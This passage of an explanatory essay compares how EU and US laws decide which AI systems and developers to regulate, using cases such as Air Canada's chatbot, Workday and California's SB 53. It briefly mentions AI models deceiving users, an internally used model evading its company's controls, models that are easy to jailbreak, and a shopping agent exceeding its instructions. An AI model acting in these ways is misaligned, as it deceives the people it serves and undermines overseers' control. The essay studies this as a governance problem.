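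The regulation also narrows the term "safety component" to exclude systems that their providers intend solely for purposes such as convenience or efficiency. It moves AI in machinery largely into the EU's machinery legislation, and it requires providers to register less information when they claim an exemption under Article 6(3).

The consumer organisation BEUC objected that the political deal behind the regulation weakened key protections, while the technology associations CCIA and DIGITALEUROPE called it a missed opportunity for deeper simplification (AI Law Wiki, *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*, 2026). EU banks welcomed the delay for high-risk systems, Clancy reported in June (*EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, 2026). In November, civil society groups urged EU leaders to support full enforcement of the Act (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*,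 2026).

The treatment of older systems strengthens BEUC's objection. A type of high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly, and its provider can keep selling new units. A lender that puts its formula into service in 2027 and leaves the design unchanged could use it to refuse applicants for years without taking on the provider's duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their designs don't change, but the exemption gives other companies a reason to keep old software.

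The industry groups also have a point, because nobody can comply efficiently with a requirement that lacks a standard. But their complaint is that the duties are unfinished, which is no reason to think the Act covers the wrong systems.

### How much influence American rules require

The United States has no general AI law like the EU's, but it has several rules that apply when software helps decide something important about a person. These rules differ in how much the software must contribute to the decision for them to apply.

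In credit law, a lender's duty to notify a rejected applicant applies whether or not software contributed to the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses an application (an "adverse action") must notify the applicant, normally within 30 days of receiving the completed application. It must also give the specific principal reasons or explain how to get them. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a further notice if the lender based its refusal "in whole or in part" on information in a credit report, so the notice is required even if the report had only a small influence.

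Colorado passed a broad AI Act in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to decisions about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. It covers technology that "materially influences" such a decision, which means the output must be a "non-de minimis factor" (more than a trivial one) and must affect the outcome, for instance by scoring or ranking people.

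A Colorado company that uses such technology must tell people beforehand. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain in plain language what part the technology played. That person can ask to correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, to have a human reconsider the decision. The reviewer must have the authority to change the result and must not "default to the system output". This last condition targets automation bias, but a company would need records of how often its reviewers disagree with the software to show that it complies.

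The Colorado law doesn't depend on a definition of AI, so it covers the lending formula even if the lender's staff wrote it by hand. It also covers prices and terms that effectively shut people out, which the EU's rule on credit scoring doesn't. But it excludes spreadsheets that need human analysis and don't use machine learning, which adds an autonomy test to a law based on role. A handwritten formula in a spreadsheet would be exempt while an employee analysed the results, but could lose the exemption once it refused people automatically.

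The law will apply to decisions made from 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that a pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the law.

The White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, sets a stricter test for federal agencies' own use of AI. It does not bind private companies. A use is "high-impact" if the AI's output is a "principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The agency must then test the system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, and give people affected a way to appeal. A use can be high-impact even with human oversight. But an agency can argue that the output was only one consideration among several, and if that is right, these duties do not apply.

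Medical device law combines a test of purpose with a test of influence. Under US law, software can be a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) infers this intent from evidence such as labels, advertising and the maker's statements. A general chatbot that explains what a mole is would usually not be a device, but the same model sold as a skin cancer detector would be.

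In 2016, Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals. To qualify, the software must let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the maker does not intend them to "rely primarily" on the recommendation. Unlike in the EU, human involvement can change the classification, but only if the design lets the human check the reasoning. Software that analyses medical images cannot use the exemption, so the mammography tool in the radiologists' experiment would have been a device however carefully they reviewed its suggestions.

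| Rule | Operative phrase | How much the software must contribute |
|---|---|---|
| US credit refusals | "adverse action" | Nothing; the refusal is enough |
| US credit reports | "in whole or in part" | Any part, if the information came from a credit report |
| Colorado | "non-de minimis factor" | More than a trivial part, with an effect on the outcome |
| EU exemptions | "materially influence" | An effect on the substance of the decision; profiling always counts |
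| US federal agencies | "principal basis" | A main ground for the decision |
| US advice to clinicians | "rely primarily" | The maker intends the clinician to depend mainly on it |

Suppose a loan officer interviews every applicant and also checks a formula's score, which changes the result for one applicant in twenty. The lender would owe every refused applicant the ordinary credit notice. Colorado's law would probably apply, because a factor that decides 5% of cases is hard to call trivial. The EU would classify the formula as high-risk because of its purpose. But if the officer worked for a federal loan programme, the score would probably not be a principal basis for the decision.

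The higher thresholds exempt tools that have little influence on decisions, but they also give an organisation a reason to describe its software as merely advisory. A regulator could check this by having staff decide a sample of cases without the score and comparing the results with their usual decisions. If half of the results changed, the software would be much more than background information. None of the phrases in the table specifies a percentage, so companies and courts will have to work out the boundaries case by case.

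### Uses that nobody listed

A rule based on a list misses whatever its drafters left out. The EU's 2024 Act, for example, did not specifically ban "nudification" apps, which produce fake intimate images of real people. The European Parliament and Council added a ban in the 2026 regulation because such systems had become widespread. The ban applies from 2 December 2026.

The wording of the ban also shows the limits of intended purpose as a test, because legislators took into account what a system can readily do as well as what it is for. The ban covers systems intended to produce such images, and also any system that foreseeably and reproducibly produces them if its provider has not put reasonable safeguards in place. A provider therefore cannot avoid the ban just by marketing its product as a general image editor.

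Some gaps come from choices of wording rather than a failure of foresight. Annex III covers AI that assesses risk and sets prices for life and health insurance. According to the Commission's draft, the annex does not cover software that decides whether a health insurance claim is valid or how much to pay. A patient whose insurer's software rejects a claim for an operation may suffer more than one who pays a slightly higher premium. Colorado's law expressly covers claims decisions.

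Defenders of lists reply that officials can update them. The Commission must review Annex III every year and can add uses by a delegated act, which is secondary legislation that takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects. Under Article 7, a new use must fall within one of the eight existing areas and pose a risk at least as great as that of the uses already listed. The Commission could therefore try to add health insurance claims, which fall under essential services, but adding a ninth area would require a new statute.

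Article 7 also requires the Commission, when it judges those risks, to consider how autonomously a system acts and whether a human can override it, among other factors. Human involvement can therefore help determine which uses are on the list, even though it has no effect on how an individual system is classified.

The power to amend is an advantage over a fixed statute, but it helps only after someone has noticed the problem. Memorandum M-25-21 deals with unforeseen uses better. It combines a general definition of high-impact AI with a list of uses that agencies must presume are high-impact. The list gives officials certainty in common cases, and the definition can cover uses that nobody thought to list. But companies would find it harder to know in advance whether such a definition covered them. That uncertainty matters more for small firms facing fines than for government agencies following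 a White House memorandum.

### The burden on simple tools

The opposite complaint is that rules based on legal role impose heavy duties on trivial software. A small recruitment agency might rank applicants using a four-input score learned from its past placements. The EU would classify this tool as high-risk, just as it would an advanced system that analyses video interviews, and the profiling rule would bar any exemption.

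Supporters answer that simple tools can do serious damage, as the crude benefits formula does, and that their simplicity makes many duties easier to meet. A lender whose formula uses income, debts and missed payments can explain a refusal in a sentence, while one that uses a large neural network may need specialists to work out why it turned someone down. A duty to give reasons is therefore easiest to meet with the simplest software, even without a special exemption.

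That reply is weaker for duties that take about as much effort for a small tool as for a large one, such as keeping a quality management system. The EU has responded by adjusting these duties to company size. The Act originally let only microenterprises use a simplified quality management system, and the 2026 regulation extends that option to all small and medium-sized companies.

Colorado excludes many simple tools by name, among them calculators, spell-checkers and databases. It also excludes tools that people use solely to summarise or organise information for human review. Such exclusions give small businesses clear answers, but they too can leave harmful cases uncovered. If a tool's summary of a benefits claim leaves out a doctor's letter, an official may refuse the claim, even though the software never scored or ranked the claimant.

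## The case for legal role: systems that make contracts or act for a client

A travel agency that replaces its booking clerks with software still owes its customers the holidays it sells them. Contract law binds the agency because it made the sale, whether a clerk or a program took the order. Supporters of role triggers think much of the law needed for AI already exists. People who make contracts, give advice or act for others have had legal duties for centuries. A court can hold them to those duties whatever tools they use, without having to measure a tool's abilities or count the steps it takes alone.

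Suppose an advisory firm pays $100,000 a year in compensation for careless advice. If the firm could avoid paying by giving the work to software that makes the same mistakes, it would save that money and its clients would bear the loss. It would then have a reason to automate even if the software was no better or cheaper than its staff. Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that people should generally not be able to reduce their duty of care by substituting an AI agent for a human one.

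### Contracts that nobody read

A contract usually requires two parties to agree, so lawyers once doubted whether two computers could make one without a person involved at the time. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute from 1999, settled this for most of the United States. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* reports that every state except New York has adopted it. Section 14 allows the parties' "electronic agents" to form a contract even if no individual knew what they did or reviewed the terms (see the Massachusetts version in the state Legislature's *Section 14*). It also allows a person and a program to form a contract.

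An electronic agent in this sense is only a tool. UETA's drafters treated an order from a company's computer as the company's own act, like an order from an employee with authority to buy. They foresaw that programs might one day learn and rewrite their own instructions, and left it to the courts to adapt to that change. The federal E-SIGN Act also recognises contracts made through electronic agents, if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

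The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a newer text, the Model Law on Automated Contracting, in July 2024 and published it with a guide for legislators (UNCITRAL, 2025). It has legal force only in countries that enact it. Article 7 sets out two steps for attributing an automated action to a person. If the parties have agreed on a procedure, for instance in the rules of a trading platform, that procedure applies. Otherwise the action is attributed to the person who uses the system to carry it out, even if the result was unexpected. In unclear cases, a court can consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited.

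Both laws refer to autonomy to remove doubt about whether a contract is valid when a system acts without human review. The buyer is bound whether or not a person reviews the system's actions, and the Model Law covers both fixed scripts and unpredictable AI agents. Under Article 10, using an automated system does not by itself excuse anyone from breaking a legal rule.

### An order for 100 instead of 10

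Suppose someone asks the shopping agent (system C) for 10 light bulbs at $8 each and it buys 100 without checking, so the bill is $800 instead of $80. The shop's website accepts the order automatically.

Under UETA, the lack of a human reviewer does not invalidate the contract, and the order counts as the user's. Section 10 lets people cancel some mistaken orders, mainly when they made the mistake themselves while dealing with the other side's program. A shopper who typed 100 by accident on the shop's website could cancel if the site gave no chance to correct the error, as long as the shopper told the shop promptly, returned the bulbs or followed its instructions for them, and had not benefited from them. That rule does not apply to this user, who typed nothing wrong. The user could also cancel if the two sides had agreed on an error check, the user had followed it, and the shop had skipped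 it when it would have caught the mistake.

Without such an agreement, the ordinary law of mistake applies. Broadly, an American court can release a buyer from a contract based on a serious mistake if the seller had reason to know of the mistake or if enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. The court will not do so if the buyer bore the risk of the mistake, and it might well decide that a buyer who lets software spend money unsupervised bears that risk.

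The Model Law also attributes the order to the user. Article 8, which countries can leave out, would then stop the shop from relying on the order if two conditions are met:

- the user could not reasonably have expected the agent to do this;
- the shop knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

The user would probably lose on the second condition, because offices often buy 100 light bulbs. If the agent had ordered 100 washing machines for delivery to a small flat, the shop should have noticed the mistake. The user could still lose on the first condition if the agent had made the same mistake a month earlier. The two laws therefore give similar results here, and neither result depends on how capable the agent is.

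The second condition is harder to apply when the shop is automated too, because no employee sees the order. UNCITRAL's members considered a rule for determining a party's state of mind in such cases, but left the question to judges. Singapore's highest court faced it in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), after a trading program sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price. The court looked at what the programmer knew or believed when writing the program. It found that the programmer did not know anyone would trade at that price by mistake, and it let the trades stand. That test suits a program that follows fixed rules, but the shopping agent's developers did not choose the number 100 or any rule that led to it.

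The Model Law doesn't cover the contract between the user and the company that supplies the agent. A user who has paid for 90 unwanted bulbs would have to rely on other law to recover the $720. The European Law Institute, a body that drafts model rules, adopted rules on digital assistants for consumers in 2025. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) sets out draft terms for businesses, which the institute has not yet approved.

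### Air Canada's chatbot

A company can also be liable for what its software tells customers before they buy. The usual example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died in November 2022, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot said that a passenger who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to a page on the site that said the airline did not accept applications after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, applied within the 90 days, and was refused.

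Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called that "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of the website, that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and that customers had no reason to check one page against another.

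Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, which required a duty of care, a false or misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance and a resulting loss. The tribunal awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, the difference between what Moffatt paid and the reduced fares. Interest and fees brought the total to 812.02 dollars.

Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, and the tribunal decided the case without that information. It could not have applied a capability trigger without knowing more about the chatbot. However, the decision has little authority as a precedent. The law lecturer Steve Hedley described it as a low-level decision that analysed the problem "only rather superficially" (Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*). The claim also depended on carelessness, so an airline that had tested its chatbot thoroughly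 might have had a better defence.

### Loyalty and care

Air Canada and Moffatt were seller and buyer, and each could look after their own interests. A fiduciary, by contrast, owes its client a duty of loyalty, which requires it to put the client's interests first and to avoid conflicts of interest, or to disclose them and get the client's consent. A trustee who sells the trust's house to a friend for half its value breaches this duty. A fiduciary also owes a duty of care, which requires competent, diligent work. A trustee would breach that duty by forgetting to insure the house.

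In the United States, investment advisers are fiduciaries under a federal statute of 1940. In 2017, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates them, confirmed that automated advisers, often called robo-advisers, have the same obligations. These services typically have clients fill in a questionnaire, then choose and manage their investments. Suppose a client answers that she needs her savings next year but would accept large losses. A competent human adviser would ask her what she meant. The duty of care gives the company behind a robo-adviser a reason to build in a similar check.

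The SEC's 2022 case against three subsidiaries of the broker Charles Schwab shows how the duty of loyalty can apply to a robo-adviser. Schwab's robo-adviser kept part of each client's money in cash. The SEC found that Schwab told clients it set the amount by a disciplined method that aimed for the best returns, when it had actually set the amount to earn a certain income from lending the cash. According to the SEC, Schwab's own data showed that clients would do worse as a result in most market conditions. The subsidiaries paid $187 million to settle, without admitting or denying the findings.

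A capability or autonomy test could not have identified this problem, because an honestly run version of the robo-adviser, with less cash in each portfolio, would have been just as capable and autonomous.

In 2023 the SEC proposed an additional rule based on the technology itself. It would have made brokers and advisers eliminate or neutralise certain conflicts of interest when they used software to predict or guide investors' behaviour. Critics objected that its definition of the technology was broad enough to cover ordinary spreadsheets. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, but advisers who use AI still owe their clients a fiduciary duty.

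### Whether software can be loyal

Some scholars want fiduciary duties to cover more of the companies that people depend on. In 2016 Balkin argued that online companies owe such duties to the people whose data they collect. Anthony Aguirre and colleagues proposed in 2020 that designers treat an AI system's loyalty to its user as a goal. For example, the provider of an AI travel assistant might earn a 20% commission ($42) on a $210 hotel room and 5% ($9) on an equally good room for $180. Under a duty of loyalty, the provider couldn't steer a user to the more expensive room for the commission without disclosing the conflict and getting the user's consent.

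In 2019, Lina Khan and David Pozen objected to Balkin's proposal because company directors already owe duties to their shareholders, whose interests often conflict with those of users. That problem is serious for a service funded by advertising, and less serious for one that its users pay for.

A more basic objection is that loyalty requires intentions. The trust lawyer Lionel Smith has argued that loyalty is a matter of motive, and that fiduciaries must act in what they believe to be the other person's interests. A program that ranks hotels has no such belief, or at least none that a court could establish, so it seems unable to be loyal or disloyal.

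Ayres and Balkin accept that current AI programs lack intentions in the human sense, but argue that the law can already handle this in two ways. Courts can ascribe an intention, as when they presume that people intend the consequences of their acts, or they can apply an objective standard, such as reasonable care, without examining anyone's mind. Ayres and Balkin would hold a company that uses a program for fiduciary work to the highest standard of care in training, supervising and maintaining it.

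They also explain why the law sometimes considers a person's state of mind. American law protects a speaker who makes an honest mistake about a public figure, because fear of being sued might keep people from speaking. A program has no liberty to protect and doesn't censor itself out of fear. They would therefore require reasonable care from the people who design and run AI, even where a human who did the same thing would be liable only for acting recklessly or knowingly. This goes further than preventing companies from escaping duties by automating. A company could be liable for its model's careless falsehood about a senator even though a journalist who made the same mistake would not be.

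Their reply works well for investment advice. The US Supreme Court held in 1963 that the SEC can stop an adviser from hiding a conflict of interest without proving that the adviser intended to harm clients. A court could also test the travel assistant objectively by running the same thousand requests with and without the commission data. If the assistant chose the more expensive room more often with the data, the provider would have to explain the difference, even if nobody had told the assistant to favour that room. The reply works less well when there is no clear measure of the client's interest, as when someone asks an assistant whether to leave a marriage.

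Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, are more willing to describe AI conduct in terms of intention. They cite experiments in which AI agents persisted with goals and formed strategies, and propose factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. They also want responsibility to fall on people and companies, without making AI a legal person.

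### The software vendor as the employer's agent

*Mobley v. Workday*, a case in the federal court in San Francisco, concerns a company that supplies software for employers' hiring decisions. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment platform. Every application failed, some within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers.

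US laws against job discrimination apply to employers and to "any agent" of an employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin rejected Mobley's argument that Workday was an employment agency, because he had not shown that it recruited candidates, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). But she found it plausible that Workday was the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated to it the job of rejecting some applicants and advancing others. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination and let the disparate-impact claims continue. Disparate impact means that a practice disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification, regardless of intent.

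The weak point of the agent theory is control. In the general law of agency, an agent acts under the control of the person it represents, yet employers cannot see how Workday's software ranks people. Chang (2026) argues in *Algorithm as Agent* that a right to control is enough, even if the employer rarely uses it. Employers can switch features off, overrule a result or end the contract. Chang would treat a vendor that scores applicants as an agent, but not one that only supplies a database.

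Vendors have two conflicting defences available. A vendor can say that it only supplies a tool and the customer makes the decisions, or that it works independently and the customer doesn't control it. Workday has relied on the first. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the company called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and said that each customer switches on and configures the features. This defence is stronger if customers set the criteria themselves, and weaker if they accept the default ranking and never look at its lower half.

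No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminates. In May 2025 Judge Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, which people must choose to join. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) noted that the bar for this step is low. In June 2026 Lin allowed claims under California law and a claim that the software uses gaps in people's work history as a sign of disability to continue (Sellers, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, 2026). Workday denies wrongdoing and says its technology considers only job qualifications.

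More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026, Workday moved to break up that group and opposed further classes that it said could include millions of applicants. The hearing on the age group is set for 9 March 2027 (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). Workday also argues that the federal age discrimination statute doesn't let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims. Two federal appeals courts have taken that view, according to HR Dive, though neither binds the court in San Francisco.

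If the agent theory survives, employers will still be liable alongside their vendors. Mills reports that a Connecticut law in effect since October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

### Therapy and health licences

Some states restrict the use of AI in professional work before any harm occurs. An Illinois law of August 2025 allows only licensed professionals to offer therapy to the public, including therapy delivered through AI. Therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, but they need the client's consent if it records or transcribes a session. They may not let it conduct therapeutic conversations, detect clients' emotions or make therapeutic decisions by itself. It may draft a treatment plan if the therapist reviews and approves the plan. Fines can reach $10,000 per violation.

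Illinois law makes no exception for programs that work well, though some evidence suggests such programs are possible. In a trial that Michael Heinz and colleagues published in 2025, 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders either used Therabot, a specially built chatbot, for four weeks or joined a waiting list. Among users with depression, symptoms fell by about half on average, much more than among those on the waiting list. The trial was short, researchers watched for signs of danger, and a waiting list is an easy comparison to beat. But even with much better evidence, a company could not sell Therabot in Illinois as a substitute for a therapist, whereas a capability test would at least give it a way to qualify.

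The law may also not cover the chatbots that people use most. It exempts self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy, and the provider of a general assistant can say that its product offers only conversation. Yet someone who talks to that assistant every night about panic attacks may depend on it as much as a patient depends on a therapist.

California restricts claims that an AI system holds a professional role. Since January 2026, a state law, AB 489, has barred companies that develop or deploy AI from using titles, letters or phrases that falsely imply that the system has a health care licence or that a licensed human is giving the advice. The ban covers what the system tells users as well as the advertising, so a companion app can break it by introducing a character as a psychiatrist. It doesn't stop a chatbot from giving bad medical advice if the chatbot doesn't pretend to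 be a licensed professional.

### Laws that deny AI legal personhood

All these rules need a person or company to bear the duty. Some legislatures have tried to ensure there always is one by preventing AI systems from bearing duties themselves. Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI, animals and inanimate objects. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also stop AI systems from owning property or serving as company directors.

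These laws prevent a company from turning a chatbot into the separate entity that Air Canada seemed to have in mind, which would have no money to pay damages. But they change little for now, because courts do not treat AI as a person and the laws do not identify who is liable instead. In a paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan argues that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient for governing AI agents. Corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have had legal personality, but that personality worked through human officeholders whom the authorities could question, prosecute or replace. An AI agent may act with no identifiable human in that position.

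### Where these duties run out

If someone runs the shopping agent (C) under a false name from a rented server and pays with cryptocurrency, the Model Law still attributes the agent's orders to that person, but the shop can't sue someone it can't find. Requiring the agent's provider or the hosting company to keep customer records could help, but that duty would apply to a company that was not a party to the sale.

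Licensing rules and the SEC's supervision of advisers can prevent harm, but most of the duties in contract and negligence lead to compensation afterwards. Compensation was adequate for Moffatt, who lost a few hundred dollars to an airline that could easily pay, but it would not be if an agent shut down a city's water supply and its owner had $10,000 in the bank. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) favour designing AI agents to obey the law. Such an agent would refuse an illegal order before anyone had to sue, but somebody would have to require developers to build it that way.

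Defendants can also argue that nobody could have foreseen what an AI agent did, which is the problem Interface raised for negligence law. Reed and colleagues point out that foreseeability also limits liability for human agents and faulty machines. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* argues that developers should not escape liability for injuries just because the exact chain of events was new or obscure. That seems right for the light bulbs, because anyone could predict that a shopping agent would sometimes get a quantity wrong, even if nobody could predict the number 100. It is harder to say what a developer should have foreseen when an agent finds a method that no human had thought of.

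Role-based duties offer the least protection against the question-answering model (B), which has no legal role. If someone uses it to break into a hospital's network, its developer has a contract with that person but not with the hospital.

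## Keying on the company, or on several features at once

A frontier developer can put people at risk before it has sold a model. A spy might copy its training methods, or an employee might sabotage the software that keeps its unreleased models secure. Those models have no legal role yet, and the danger comes as much from weak security and poor staff vetting as from what the models can do.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) conclude that rules for the most advanced AI should mainly key on the companies that develop it. On this view, capability, autonomy and legal role are all flawed bases for such rules because they describe AI systems rather than the companies behind them. Their paper, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, comes from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank.

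### A trigger based on spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording for a statute that covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing broadly capable AI models in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The figure is an illustration, and a legislature could choose another or count only spending on compute. They estimate that five to ten American companies are at the frontier.

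One reason for this approach is that companies change more slowly than models. In September 2024 OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 and a much smaller version, o1-mini. The small model beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but a compute trigger would have missed it, because its training compute was almost certainly below the threshold of 10^26 operations used in American rules. A trigger based on the company's spending would have covered OpenAI whichever model it released.

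Some risks also come from combinations of systems. In one of Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer has a highly autonomous agent without dangerous biological knowledge and a weaker model with it. Each might pass a safety test alone, but together they could be dangerous. A company-wide duty to assess risks would cover the combination.

Rules that key on the company also avoid the need to define a "new model", which is difficult because developers constantly retrain and combine existing models. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a covered company could report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities it has found, and report separately before decisions that carry serious risk. The company would also have less reason to avoid looking for dangerous capabilities, because the law would apply whether or not it found any.

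They compare AI developers to banks. A failure inside a bank can make a safe account risky overnight, while a pill that has left the factory usually stays as safe as it was. American law therefore regulates many financial firms as whole companies but approves drugs one by one.

Rules on models and uses would still play a smaller role. The paper doesn't cover narrow software such as the lending formula (system A), so other laws would have to protect rejected applicants. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that use rules can do much about a frontier model that learned during training to deceive people, because its users are unlikely to notice.

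They also think use rules burden too many people. Their example is HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required impact assessments for AI that could materially affect someone's access to a job. They think it plausibly covers an employer who advertises a vacancy on social media, since an algorithm decides who sees the post. That is a good objection to the bill's wording, but drafters can narrow it and still regulate uses, as Colorado did in 2026.

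### Small firms, open weights and split companies

A company can train a powerful model for far less than $1 billion. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $70 million, so a developer could spend several times that on staff and experiments and still be exempt.

Bommasani and colleagues advised California against generic company-level thresholds partly for this reason, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek as a small company with an influential model. They also warned that such thresholds could cover huge companies in other industries that are only trying out AI. A threshold based on AI spending solves the second problem, because a supermarket chain with enormous sales spends little on training general models, but it doesn't help with companies like DeepSeek.

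*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI by performance. A general-purpose model or system qualifies if it is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests, regardless of how much its developer spent.

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their trigger could miss dangerous models behind the frontier. But they argue that the leading companies would still pose distinctive risks, so a company rule would be necessary even if it weren't enough. They admit they have no "very good answer" for the other models. Strict limits on possessing powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might fail without international cooperation, so they put more hope in protecting critical infrastructure.

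This reply justifies having a rule that keys on the company, but that rule can be the main one only while the most dangerous models belong to the companies that spend the most. That may not last long, because small open models follow closely behind frontier models on general tests.

Open weights make the problem worse, because people can alter the copies they download. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a Llama 2 model for less than $200 of compute, and no spending threshold would cover someone with that budget.

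In July 2026 Ball criticised open-weight models on other grounds, calling them "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in frontier development, according to Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026). He now works for OpenAI, which the proposed trigger would cover.

A large developer might also try to avoid the rules by splitting itself up. A company that spends $1.5 billion a year could divide the work among three subsidiaries that spend $500 million each. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that banking and labour law already have ways to treat companies under common control as one, and that a sham would be obvious in such a small industry. Their sample wording doesn't add the subsidiaries' spending together, so a legislature should expressly require this. A large company that hires a truly independent start-up to build its model would be harder to deal with.

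### Compute and revenue in state law

American states have combined a test of the model with a test of the company. The heaviest duties in California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), apply only to a developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and that, "together with its affiliates", had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

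These developers must publish a safety framework that covers several of the risks that concern Ball and Ramakrishnan, including theft of unreleased models and a model used inside the company getting around its controls. By default, the developers must also send the state a summary of their assessments of internal risks every three months. Frontier developers with less revenue have lighter reporting duties.

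Four invented companies show whom each test leaves out:

| Company | Largest training run (FLOP) | Revenue last year | Yearly spending on general AI models | California's law | $1 billion spending test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established lab | 5 × 10^26 | $8 billion | $6 billion | All duties | Covered |
| New lab with rich investors | 2 × 10^26 | $20 million | $1.2 billion | Lighter duties | Covered |
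| Efficient developer | 6 × 10^25 | $700 million | $300 million | No duties | Not covered |
| Bank that licenses a model | None | $10 billion | None | No duties | Not covered |

DeepSeek is a real example of the efficient developer. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) wrote in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* that DeepSeek's latest models fell below the compute threshold, although US government tests had found them far easier to hijack or jailbreak than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

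Exempting the new lab is stranger. *More on SB 53*, a newsletter post from before the bill passed, objects that a model trained with 10^26 operations is no safer because a start-up built it. The post also warns that a jump in duties at $500 million can discourage companies from growing past that threshold. But it offers a practical argument for the exemption, which is that expensive compliance could protect established companies from new competitors.

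Legislators had the same reason. According to a California Assembly analysis, they first added a $100 million revenue test to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. According to a later Assembly analysis, they raised it to $500 million to address opponents' concerns. They acknowledged in the law's findings that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future.

The revenue test is meant to identify companies that can afford the duties, not to measure risk. It works poorly for a lab funded by investors rather than revenue. But it is simple to apply, because a company knows every January whether last year's revenue exceeded the threshold.

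New York's RAISE Act originally used a better measure of a lab's resources, its spending on compute. The act defined a large developer as one that had trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million on compute for such models, JD Supra reported. That definition would probably have covered the new lab in the table, whose largest run would cost about $140 million at Heim and Koessler's prices. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated to replace it with California's revenue test so that both states would have the same benchmark, according to the National Law Review.

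The amended act exempts universities engaged in academic research. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that companies are also not frontier developers if they only use, license, host or build on other developers' models. Illinois uses the same compute and revenue tests, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). DLA Piper (2026) reports that a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would also require large frontier developers to hire independent auditors.

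### How "and" and "or" change coverage

California joins its tests with "and", so a company must meet both before the heaviest duties apply. A legislature could instead write "or", so that meeting either test is enough, which can make those duties apply much more broadly.

Take an invented population of 1,000 AI systems, of which 50 are dangerous. A capability test catches 30 of the dangerous systems and wrongly flags 40 of the 950 harmless ones. A role test also catches 30 dangerous systems but flags 150 harmless ones. Suppose the tests are independent, meaning that a dangerous system caught by one is no more or less likely to be caught by the other, and likewise for harmless systems. Then:

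dangerous systems that meet both tests = 50 × (30/50) × (30/50) = 18

harmless systems that meet both tests = 950 × (40/950) × (150/950) ≈ 6

The number of systems that meet at least one test is the sum of the two tests' totals minus the systems that meet both, which would otherwise count twice. That gives 30 + 30 − 18 = 42 dangerous systems and about 40 + 150 − 6 = 184 harmless ones.

| Rule | Dangerous systems caught | Dangerous systems missed | Harmless systems flagged | Dangerous share of all flagged |
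|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability alone | 30 | 20 | 40 | 43% |
| Role alone | 30 | 20 | 150 | 17% |
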